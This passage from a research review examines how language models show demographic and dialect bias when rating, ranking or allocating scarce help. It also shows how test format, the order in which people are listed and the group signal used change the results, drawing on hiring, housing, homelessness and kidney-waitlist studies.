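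Rewriting the cases in a different style, such as a more emotional one, changed the score by a comparable amount, which is one reason for caution. The profiles were also only a paragraph long and had no correct answers, so the test could not show whether the instructions improved the decisions. Tamkin and colleagues say that a good result on their test would not be enough to justify using a model in such decisions.

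### The same message in another dialect

If an agency deletes names, race and sex from its files, an interview transcript or a claimant's letter will still show how the person speaks or writes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether dialect alone could trigger bias. They gave 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-4, tweets in African American English or standard American English ("I be so happy" or "I am so happy") and asked about the person who wrote them, without mentioning race.

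The models linked the African American English texts to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant already found guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Checks with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the pattern.

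These figures combine pairs of tweets that meant the same thing with unpaired tweets that differed in content as well as dialect, so they do not come from a pure identity-swap test, but Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave broadly consistent results. The models also decided each case from a single tweet, which no court would do. The gap between 68.7% and 62.1% is therefore evidence that dialect influences the models' answers, but a poor guide to how much it would matter with a full case file.

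The study also showed that an audit that changes only the stated race can give false reassurance, because it can miss bias against the dialect. GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback, and its predecessor GPT-3 was not. When the prompt named African Americans, the favourability of the words the models chose rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt contained only the dialect, the score hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03.

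Later tests found the same kind of bias in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model in OpenAI's GPT-4 series to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. They divided the average difference within pairs by its standard deviation, a measure on which 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When the models rated each tweet separately, most gaps were small to medium. The gap for how articulate a tweet was ranged from 0.59 to 0.69, in favour of standard English, while the gap for determination was below 0.2. Most gaps grew when a model rated both versions side by side.

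In the most recent of these tests, which concerns housing, Abdullah and Orji gave ten models 260 sentences in four varieties of English. They measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with positive or negative adjectives when screening a tenant, accepting a neighbour or choosing a roommate. All ten models judged African American English and Nigerian Pidgin more negatively than standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin generally fared worst. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English in tenant screening but worse as the relationship became more personal. Since the models treated two varieties from the same country differently, the results suggest that they respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to the speaker's origin. But a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so real speakers might get different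 results. The test also measured only the probabilities of adjectives, not decisions about tenants.

None of these studies used real asylum or benefits files. Tamkin and colleagues came closest, using short invented profiles of visa and welfare applicants.

### Does more information about the person shrink the gap?

The theory in the previous section predicts that a person's group should matter most when the file contains little else. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues tested this in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) by varying the amount and kind of information. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini Flash 3.5, to act as a school counsellor and answer multiple-choice questions about students on topics such as college plans, gifted programmes and discipline.

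Each description came in 15 versions. One said only "a student", and the others added a label for race and gender, social class or immigrant background. The descriptions also had nine levels of detail. The lowest gave only the label. Others added background, vague praise or criticism, or concrete facts such as grades and attendance, and two combined facts with opinions that contradicted them. With ten decision settings, ten variations of each description and three questions per setting, each model answered 15 × 9 × 10 × 10 × 3 = 40,500 questions. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4 and subtracted the average for "a student" from the average for each group.

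The gaps were largest for social class. When given no other information about a student, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below the baseline, "a student", and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above it, a gap of 0.98 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Race had mixed effects. For instance, the models rated African American girls 0.37 points above the baseline for college plans, but Hispanic boys 0.28 points below it for gifted programmes.

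Adding concrete information reduced the bias on average, while vague remarks helped much less. The average gap, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with facts such as grades. For social class, it fell from 0.31 with only the label to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. When the remarks were vague and critical, the models rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled "a student".

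Facts did not always close the gap. When given ordinary grades and attendance figures, DeepSeek Reasoner still rated the labelled groups an average of 0.29 points above the baseline. Facts reversed the gap on the question of whether a student's problems came from lack of effort or from outside causes. With vague praise, the models rated immigrant students as more to blame than the baseline student by 0.25 points, but with average grades they rated them as less to blame by 0.30 points. GPT-5.2 had the smallest gaps overall, with no significant difference for 13 of the 14 groups, while Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest split by social class.

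The result supports agencies asking a model to judge specific facts instead of general impressions. But a detailed file may not be enough, because the portraits Rickman used were full of specific conditions and Gemma's summaries still differed by gender. A model answering a question can use every fact in the file, whereas a model writing a summary has to omit most of them. In one of Gemma's pairs, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". If a second model or an official then worked from the summary alone, the woman would become one of the vaguely described people for whom group labels matter most.

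### Difference or amplification

Most of these results show a difference between groups but not bias amplification, because none of the experiments recorded how officials treat the same pairs of files. This applies to Gemma's summaries, Claude 2.0's decisions, the imaginary trials, the ratings of students and the housing adjectives. The gap between groups in the input can't serve as the baseline, because it is zero by design and any difference in the output would then count as amplification.

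Some experiments provide a baseline for human bias. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2025 experiment in Toronto in which Black applicants for rented homes got positive replies nearly 12 percentage points less often than white applicants. A model that handled the same enquiries would amplify the bias only if its gap were wider than that.

Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of models with human stereotypes comes closest to being evidence of amplification. Since 1933, psychologists have repeatedly asked Americans to choose adjectives that describe African Americans. The words that the models linked most strongly to African American English were more negative than those people chose in any of these surveys. But the people were describing a named ethnic group and may have censored their answers, while the models were describing the unnamed writer of a tweet. The comparison also covers only stereotypes,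 not decisions, so it cannot show that a model would treat applicants worse than an official would.

Llama 3 showed no measurable difference on the care records, and GPT-5.2 showed none for most groups of students. Published results of this kind seem to be rare. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, found that 93.7% of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias reported it. That share may be inflated, because journals tend to prefer positive findings, and it doesn't measure the size of the effects. A result of "no difference" also depends on how strict the test is. BART called women's choices "unwise" 12 times and men's 5 times. Rickman found that this difference was not statistically significant, but a single such remark in a woman's file might change how a care worker responds to her.

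## Why tests of bias give opposite answers

Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 favoured racial minorities over white men, but other researchers using similar methods have found bias against minorities, or none. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier studies: two found bias in favour of women and minorities, four found bias against them, and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed studies, by Nghiem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 preferred candidates with women's names when choosing from a group, but suggested lower pay for them when setting salaries one at a time.

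Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same test, made up of 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced white names more often by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. (Two of those nine results would not survive a correction for testing so many models.)

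The human baseline for this test is the earlier experiment with real applications to 108 large US firms, in which employers favoured white names by 1.6 points. Compared with those employers, GPT-3.5 slightly amplified the bias, while the newer models removed or reversed it. The comparison is rough because the models saw a structured profile and gave a one-word answer.

To find out why the same model gives opposite answers in different tests, researchers have to keep the model fixed and vary the test, because differences between models can't be the cause.

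### The same appeals in three formats

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using 1.3 million real campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe as a guide. Adding names typical of four racial groups and two genders turned these into 600 appeals. Each hardship came in five versions: no stated cause, an outside cause such as a lay-off, a cause the claimant had chosen, a stigmatised cause such as drink-driving, and the same stigmatised cause plus an effort to put things right.

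Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked sets of two to five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each set. Some sets were transparent, with the same appeal repeated under different names. Others were disguised, with a different hardship for each name, and Lukk rotated the pairings so that no group had the stronger appeals overall.

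| Compared with white claimants | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated alone (1 to 5) | 0.09 points higher | 0.06 points higher | 0.05 points higher |
| Ranked side by side | no difference | 0.044 places lower | 0.067 places lower |

The models favoured all three minority groups when rating claimants, but placed two of them, Hispanic and Asian claimants, lower when ranking. The margin of error for Hispanic claimants' ranking just includes zero, so the reversal is statistically clear only for Asian claimants. That reversal is also small, at 0.067 places, or about one place in every 15 lists.

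Disguise made a larger difference when the models divided money. In transparent sets that varied race or gender, the typical model gave everyone an equal share every time. In disguised sets, it did so only 2% of the time for race and 28% for gender. The average race gap rose from $36 to $121, and the gender gap from $25 to $102. With four claimants in each race set, $121 is about 5% of an equal share. These averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so random variation increases them. Disguised sets allow more of this variation, so some of the increase may be noise.

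The stated cause of the hardship mattered far more than race or gender. Claimants with an outside cause got an average of $469 more than those whose own choices had caused the problem, who got $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause. Describing an effort to put things right added $795. In a smaller test, an instruction to consider who would benefit most raised the typical gap between outside and self-inflicted causes from $165 to $280. A benefits office that used such a model might penalise claimants for being frank about a mistake, even if its rules took only need into account.

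Lukk scored each model on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias | Average size of race and gender gaps, in standard deviations | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Deservingness alignment | How strongly the model follows people's usual views of who deserves help | 0.46 to 1.33 |
| Cross-task consistency | Whether gaps stay the same across rating, ranking and dividing money | 0.74 to 0.88 |
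| Cross-context consistency | Whether gaps stay the same in transparent and disguised sets | 0.85 to 0.95 |

All 14 models did well on the first criterion, with gaps far below 0.2, the level that counts as small. But that score combines transparent and disguised sets, so it understates the gaps in the disguised ones. Lukk stresses that a high score on the second criterion isn't necessarily good, because a model scores higher by copying human judgements that may be unfair. The study didn't ask people to judge the same appeals, so it can't show whether the models amplify human bias.

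### How one set of scores can point both ways

A reversal like this can happen even if a model scores everyone the same way in both formats. Suppose the invented housing office tests a model on four pairs of files. The files in each pair are identical except that one is labelled as a long-settled resident's and the other as a recent arrival's. The model's underlying scores have one decimal place, but its ratings are whole numbers.

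| Pair | Long-settled resident's score | Recent arrival's score | Ratings | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4 and 4 | Long-settled resident |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3 and 3 | Long-settled resident |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3 and 3 | Long-settled resident |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2 and 2 | Long-settled resident |

Both groups have an average rating of 3, so a test that compares average ratings finds no bias. But if the office has one home for each pair and follows the model's ranking, long-settled residents get all four homes.

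If the recent arrival's score in pair 4 rises from 1.7 to 2.7, which rounds to 3, the rating test now favours recent arrivals by 3.25 to 3 on average, but long-settled residents still come first in three of the four pairs. The results differ because the size of each difference affects the average but not the ranking. Lukk's data do not show whether this caused the reversal in the charitable appeals.

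Side-by-side comparison appears to magnify small differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), four models judged texts that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. When the models scored each text separately, 85% to 93% of pairs tied. When they compared the two directly, they declared ties only 2% to 7% of the time, although the instructions allowed ties. In a second test, the researchers made the less favoured text more assertive, wordy or flattering. This changed about 35% of the direct comparisons but only 9% of the judgements based on separate scores. The models were judging texts, not people, but a name could decide a close comparison between two applicants in the same way.

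### A placebo test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using 12 basic applications in each area and the same 40 names as Lukk. They had the models rate applications, make yes-or-no decisions and rank sets of four. Unlike Lukk, they allowed ties in the rankings.

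They built four kinds of set:

| | Same application four times | Four applications of differing quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Names from four racial groups** | Transparent race test | Disguised race test |
| **Names from one racial group** | Placebo, where only a hobby or neighbourhood differs | Disguised placebo, with made-up groups |

If a model ranks four racial groups equally, it might have detected a bias test and adjusted its answer, or it might be responding to four otherwise identical applications. The placebo varies only the applicants' hobby or neighbourhood, a difference that should not matter and has nothing to do with race. The models ranked applicants equally in every placebo test, as they did in every transparent race test, so the ties were not specific to race.

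That result weakens part of Lukk's interpretation. Lukk argued that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because the models rarely split the money equally when the cause of hardship varied. But a hobby is a better control than the cause of hardship, because many people would consider the cause a reason to give more or less help, and few would say the same of a hobby.

Disguised comparisons are necessary because a transparent test in which every set ties doesn't show how a model would rank applicants who differ. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what a transparent race test was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias, compared with 2% for disguised race tests. When the question was multiple choice and included the option "a test of fairness or demographic bias", the models chose that option for 70% of the disguised race tests. The list of options evidently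 suggested the answer, because the models also chose it for 74% of the disguised placebos, which contained no racial comparison.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', about half the advantage in Lukk's study. With extra data, the researchers could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places in the ranking of Black job applicants.

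This is weaker evidence against Lukk's reversal than it seems. Lukk found a ranking penalty of 0.067 places for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant penalty for Asian applicants, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out one that small. The same is true of all groups in lending and triage. To check sensitivity, they also planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

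When the researchers reran the charitable appeals on their five models, the results were in the same directions as Lukk's but too imprecise to confirm them. The reversal might depend on something about those appeals, or on forcing models to rank without ties. It might also be partly chance.

The order in which the test listed applicants affected their ranking about as much as race or gender did. Being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The uncertainty range for the difference between these effects includes zero, so the study doesn't show that order matters more. The claim in its abstract that "audit verdicts reflect audit construction more than demographic bias" therefore goes further than this result.

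The researchers also found an error in one of their own checks. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to fall 0.32 points below white applicants', but the Black names in that part of the study were attached to weaker applications. When they compared applications of similar strength, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points. Without this correction, they would have reported a racial gap several times larger than any other in the study.

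### Who is listed first

The order in which people appeared had a larger effect in two studies that made models choose between two people. Rozado (2026) tested 20 models on 24 kinds of decision, including asylum, medical triage and eviction, in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped. When being chosen was good for the person, the models picked whoever came first 57.2% of the time. They picked women 56.4% of the time, although the two medical decisions showed no significant gender gap. When being chosen was bad, as in a deportation, the order effect mostly disappeared and the models picked women 48.7% of the time. Ethnicity had very little effect in either case.

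In a companion study, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models compared pairs of CVs for 70 occupations and chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they rated the same CVs separately from 1 to 10, women scored an average of 0.09 standard deviations higher, a negligible difference that was not significant for any single model. Side-by-side comparison therefore seems to have enlarged a slight preference for women. The models had an even stronger preference for the first-listed candidate, whom they chose 63.5% of the time.

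An order effect can become a bias between groups if an office lists one group first more often, which could happen with alphabetical lists. Suppose a model picks the first person 57.2% of the time and members of group A come first in 60% of the pairs. Then group A gets 0.6 × 57.2% + 0.4 × 42.8% = 51.4% of the choices and group B gets 48.6%. That gap of nearly 3 points is larger than the one Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, and it would exist even if the names had no effect on the model's choices.

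Rozado recommends averaging several runs with the candidates in random order. This would stop any group from benefiting systematically, but Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, argue that it may not identify the better candidate. In their illustration, one candidate is worth 5.0 and the other 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. A model with no randomness always picks whoever is listed first, so each candidate wins once across the two orders and they tie. Yin and colleagues suggest running the comparison many times at a higher temperature, which lets the stronger candidate win more often.

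In their experiments on three small older models, the effect also depended on the quality of the candidates. Being listed first helped when the field was strong, while later positions had the advantage when it was weak. An office therefore couldn't correct for the effect by applying a fixed penalty to the first candidate on the list.

### Names, dialects and other signals

Most of these studies used names to indicate a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other signals would lead to the same conclusions. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, asking for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled that a user was Black or white through a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations by real people from that group,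 or dialect (African American English or standard American English).

In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, at least two signals gave statistically clear race gaps in opposite directions. The same was true of gender, which was tested without the dialect signal. A test using only one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. But the majority isn't necessarily right. Dialect disagreed with it most often, yet may be the most realistic signal in a claimant's letter.

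Different signals of a person's group can give different results, partly because models don't always connect the signal with the group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99% of the users labelled as Black, but only 9% to 36% from names and about 10% from dialect. A test that relies on names may find no gap because the model hasn't inferred the person's race.

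Signals also change other features of the text. Earlier conversations make a prompt longer, for example, and a different dialect changes its grammar. One of the smaller models, OLMo 2, never guessed that a writer of African American English was Black, but it still had the largest dialect gaps of the three, so it was apparently responding to the language itself. An applicant would be treated differently either way, but telling the model to ignore race might do little to close such a gap. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six signals in seven models and also warn against drawing conclusions from a single signal.

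### Copying the real decision

A test of bias should copy the decision it checks. If an agency uses a model on one asylum file at a time, it should test the model that way. If it wants a priority list for housing, the test should have the model rank many applicants together, with a realistic mix of strong and weak cases in the order the office would list them. The test should allow ties only if the office does, and it should use the signals in real files, such as names and the claimants' own writing.

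The agency's own instructions belong in the test too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favoured non-white candidates when a job advert used inclusive language, and some penalised them when the advert stressed cultural fit. Vohra and Ravikiran's plain rewordings made no detectable difference, so the meaning of an instruction may matter more than its exact phrasing.

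Choosing ratings over rankings doesn't always avoid the problem. Suppose a model gives 40 households the top rating, but the office has only ten homes. If the office asks the model to choose among the 40, the decision becomes a ranking. An agency can look for hidden differences by examining the probability a model assigns to each answer, as well as the answer itself. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) proposes a testing procedure that does this and also swaps the order of the options. In the housing example above, such a test might detect the 0.1-point differences that disappear in the rounded ratings.

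### Are the published findings artefacts?

Some evidence supports the view that many published findings of bias are artefacts of the test. The gaps are often small, they can change direction with the format or the signal, and Vohra and Ravikiran nearly produced a large false one by accident. A single test in one format is therefore equally weak evidence that a model is biased in general or that it is fair.

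But an office has to choose a format, and that choice has real effects on applicants. If a model puts one group lower only when it ranks people side by side, that group will lose homes in an office that ranks people side by side, even if the same model rates them generously one at a time. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that each format captures a different part of a model's behaviour, although changing the format often changed which of the three small models it tested looked more biased. The sceptic's argument is strongest against results from formats that no office would use, such as ranking four identical applications.

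Format also affects people's judgements, though not necessarily in the same way. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, found that evaluators relied more on group stereotypes when they judged candidates separately and more on individual performance when they compared them. Comparison seems to have reduced gender bias in those evaluators, whereas in Rozado's CV study it increased the models' preference for women. To test whether a model amplifies officials' bias, both must therefore judge the same cases in the same format. If officials compare applicants side by side and the model rates them one at a time, any difference in bias could come from the format alone.

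## Experiments on ranking people for scarce help

*Street-Level AI* used real cases rather than invented applicants. The researchers had language models rank people who sought homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024, then compared the rankings with the city's official scores and with who received intensive help.

### How St. Louis scores households

US federal policy requires homelessness services to consider vulnerability when allocating housing. St. Louis has used two prioritisation scores for this. The better known is the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire that more than a thousand North American communities have used. People answer questions such as where they sleep, how often they have been homeless and whether they owe money. Answers that suggest greater vulnerability add points. For example, someone who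 usually sleeps outdoors gets a point, but someone who usually sleeps in a shelter does not. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) describes a version with totals from 0 to 17.

There are separate forms for single adults (35 questions), families (54) and young people (41). Single adults and young people need a total of 8 to reach the highest priority band, and families need 9. The second score, the Risk/Medical Frailty Score, is based on 25 questions, many of them about illnesses such as diabetes, severe asthma and kidney disease.

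The VI-SPDAT has well-known faults. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that White clients in Los Angeles tended to score higher than others, and that researchers found the score did not accurately capture vulnerability. The city's housing authority now uses the score to decide who is eligible, but no longer to order the queue. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes how, even when the score had more influence there, staff who discussed a case could decide that it misrepresented the person.

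A model that disagrees with the VI-SPDAT is therefore not necessarily wrong. But these scores came from a political process in which communities decided who should get help first. An office that switched to a model's ranking would be changing that decision, perhaps without noticing.

### Choosing between two households

The first of the study's two tasks used ten pairs of household profiles from an earlier experiment on lay people by Kube and colleagues (2022). For each pair, a model had to give one household transitional housing, which is long-term and comes with support, and the other a place in an emergency shelter. Eight models took part, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, under four conditions:

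| Condition | What the model had to go on |
|---|---|
| No prediction | Household details, such as income, children and disability |
| Only prediction | The household's risk (low, medium or high) of needing homelessness services again within two years |
| Prediction first | Household details, with an instruction to predict the risk before choosing |
| Shared prediction | Household details and the risk |

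Each model judged each pair ten times per condition, for 3,200 choices in all. A model's score is the percentage of its choices that gave the housing to the lower-risk household, the one more likely to stay housed.

When the models were given only household details, they followed no consistent principle. A model might favour the higher-risk household in one pair and the lower-risk household in the next, although it usually made the same choice each time for the same pair. When they were given only the risk, every model became consistent. Seven favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the higher-risk one, with a score of 6. When the models were given both kinds of information, most moved towards the preference they had shown with the risk alone.

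Lay people had behaved in much the same way, but making a prediction first had pushed about a third of them towards the lower-risk household, while it had no clear effect on the models. Ten pairs support only a loose comparison, and the results from lay people may not apply to caseworkers.

Those seven models' preference also conflicts with the practice in St. Louis, where the most vulnerable households are supposed to come first. The prompt explained that transitional housing was scarce and asked the model to decide, but it did not mention this rule.

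### From pairs to a full ranking

The second task used real questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To protect the respondents' confidentiality, the researchers ran the models on their own computers. This limited them to two small models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Both date from 2024 or earlier.

Models are unreliable at sorting hundreds of people at once, so the researchers again asked the model to compare two households at a time. The 325 single adults form 52,650 possible pairs. The researchers included each pair with 40% probability, and the model judged each of the resulting 21,000 or so pairs once.

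A method called Rank Centrality turned the results of the comparisons into a ranked list. It uses a random walk that starts at a random household and repeatedly moves to one that beat the current household in a comparison. Over time, the walk spends the most time at households that win often, especially against others that also win often. The method scores each household by the share of time the walk spends there and ranks the households by score.

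The researchers did all of this twice for each model and group, then compared the lists using Spearman's rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of households. Identical lists give 1, reversed lists give −1 and unrelated lists give about 0.

| | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second | Llama against VI-SPDAT (two runs) | DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT (two runs) |
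|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

### How unstable the rankings were

In St. Louis, 68 of the 325 single adults received intensive help. Suppose the city had given 68 homes to the people Llama ranked highest. With a correlation of 0.25 between runs and normally distributed scores, only about 22 of them would also have received a home based on a second run. Two random draws of 68 people would have about 14 in common.

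Too few comparisons can't explain this, because each single adult appeared in about 130, enough for even a modest preference to show. If the list had followed the share of comparisons won, a correlation of 0.25 would mean that a typical person's underlying chance of winning was only about 2.5 percentage points away from 50%. Llama's choices were nearly random with respect to the people being compared. A model that mostly picked whichever household came first in the prompt could produce the same pattern if the order varied, but the paper reports no test of this.

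The researchers also looked for the answers that best predicted a household's position, but these changed from run to run. Among single adults, living in a car counted slightly in a person's favour in one Llama ranking and slightly against in the other. Unanswered questions were often among the strongest predictors. That would be worrying in a real queue, but a statistical model fitted to such a noisy ranking will partly describe the noise.

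### A repeat with a better prompt

A year later, the same team studied the same households again in *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026). They again used small models, including the same version of Llama, but changed the procedure. In the new prompt, they defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homelessness services again within two years despite receiving help now, allowed ties, and asked for a short reason. They also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1.

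The rankings became far more stable. The follow-up used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For Llama, tau between two runs was 0.90 for single adults, 0.88 for families and 0.92 for young people. No model scored below 0.85 for any group. A tau of 0.90 means 95% of pairs are in the same order on both lists. In the example with 68 homes, about 62 people would get a home in both runs, up from 22.

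The instability in the first study was therefore not inevitable with small models or these records. The team changed several things at once, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain, but they report that asking for a brief explanation made the answers more consistent than asking for the decision alone. They also revised the prompts repeatedly to achieve high consistency, so an office that typed in a quick request might still get results like those of the first study, which set out to copy that situation. *Beyond Automation* (Pokharel, 2025) describes that study as a test of "off-the-shelf" use.

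Stable lists can still rest on contradictory choices. A model might put household A above B, B above C, and C above A. The follow-up measured how common such circular trios were:

consistency = 1 − (circular trios / the largest number possible)

On the household records, average consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, which means about 2% to 5% of trios were circular, compared with 25% if the model had chosen at random between each pair. Qwen, one of the three models, had the most stable lists for all three groups but more circular trios than Llama. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that an agency should measure both list stability and the rate of circular trios. It can estimate the latter by having the model compare every pair among 30 households, which takes only 435 comparisons.

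### Did the models follow the local rule?

The 2025 rankings' correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.22 with the VI-SPDAT and from −0.03 to 0.16 with the medical frailty score. These correlations are weak partly because the rankings are unstable, and noise pulls a ranking's correlation with anything else towards zero. If two runs of a ranking correlate at 0.25, the ranking could be expected to correlate at only about 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) even with a score that captured the model's underlying preferences perfectly.

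All six of Llama's correlations with the VI-SPDAT were negative, which noise doesn't explain. Llama apparently had a slight tendency to rank people lower when they scored as more vulnerable on the questionnaire. It may have favoured households that seemed likely to do well, as most of the larger models did in the first task.

But the prompt for this task also left out the rule that the most vulnerable come first. The study therefore shows that the models did not work out the local rule on their own, but not whether they would have followed it if told. A researcher could test for context blindness by giving a model the same households under two stated rules, such as "most vulnerable first" and "most likely to benefit first", and checking whether the ranking changed accordingly. The follow-up did define vulnerability, but it did not compare the new, steadier rankings with the official scores.

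### Predicting who received help

Caseworkers can depart from the scores, so a model might match their decisions better than the scores do. The researchers tested this using AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen household that received intensive help above a randomly chosen one that did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

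| | VI-SPDAT | Medical frailty score | Llama (two runs) | DeepSeek (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults (68 recipients) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.51 |
| Families (116 recipients) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| Young people (103 recipients) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.51 |

The models did no better overall than the official scores, which were close to useless for families and young people. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT did best, but its margin of error (0.62 to 0.76) overlaps with Llama's (0.54 to 0.69 in the first run). The official scores also had an advantage, since caseworkers were supposed to use them to make the decisions. No ranking could have predicted those decisions very well, because they also depended on which homes were available at the time.

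Llama's rankings of single adults predicted who got help better than chance in both runs. Oddly, they did so even though they were slightly negatively correlated with the VI-SPDAT, which also predicted who got help. Llama's rankings may reflect something that caseworkers valued and the questionnaire didn't capture. *Discretionary Trees* found that when St. Louis had looser rules, caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from it. This explanation is speculative because there were only 68 recipients.

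### The missing test of bias

Neither St. Louis study measured differences by race or sex, so the instability and the disagreement with the official scores are not evidence of bias amplification. The follow-up's improved consistency doesn't rule it out either, because, as Pokharel and colleagues point out, their measures cannot detect a model that is biased in a perfectly consistent way.

If the St. Louis records were linked to data on race, researchers could use them to test directly whether a model amplifies bias. They could compare the racial gap in selection across three groups of 68 single adults: those the model ranks highest, those with the highest VI-SPDAT scores, and those who received help. If the model's gap were wider than one or both of the others, it would be amplifying the bias of the score, the caseworkers, or both. The test would need many repeated runs because 68 places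 is a small number.

### Ranking patients for kidneys

*Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared groups using real US records of kidney donors and patients waiting for a transplant. For each of 20 kidneys, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro considered 15 patients who matched the donor in blood type, height and weight. In one task the model chose a single patient, and in another it ranked all 15. The researchers shuffled the patients into three orders and ran each order five times, for 300 trials per model in each version of a task.

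The researchers ran each task with and without the patients' blood type, height and weight in the prompt. The table shows how often each model chose a patient from each group, first with those facts and then without them. The second column shows the number of choices that would match each group's share of the patients.

| | Proportional share | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
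| White | 123 | 121, then 49 | 120, then 54 | 81, then 142 |
| Black | 90 | 114, then 108 | 95, then 115 | 83, then 76 |
| Hispanic | 60 | 44, then 101 | 59, then 106 | 94, then 62 |
| Asian | 25 | 21, then 42 | 22, then 25 | 42, then 18 |

Removing three medical facts more than halved the number of White patients chosen by Claude and GPT-4o, but raised the number chosen by Gemini by three quarters. Chance may explain some of these swings, because the 300 trials are 15 repeats of only 20 decisions. If a model always chose the same patient for a given kidney, each decision would add 15 to one group's total, and chance could easily move the White total by about 30 either way. Claude's fall from 121 to 49 White patients would then be a net change of about five decisions.

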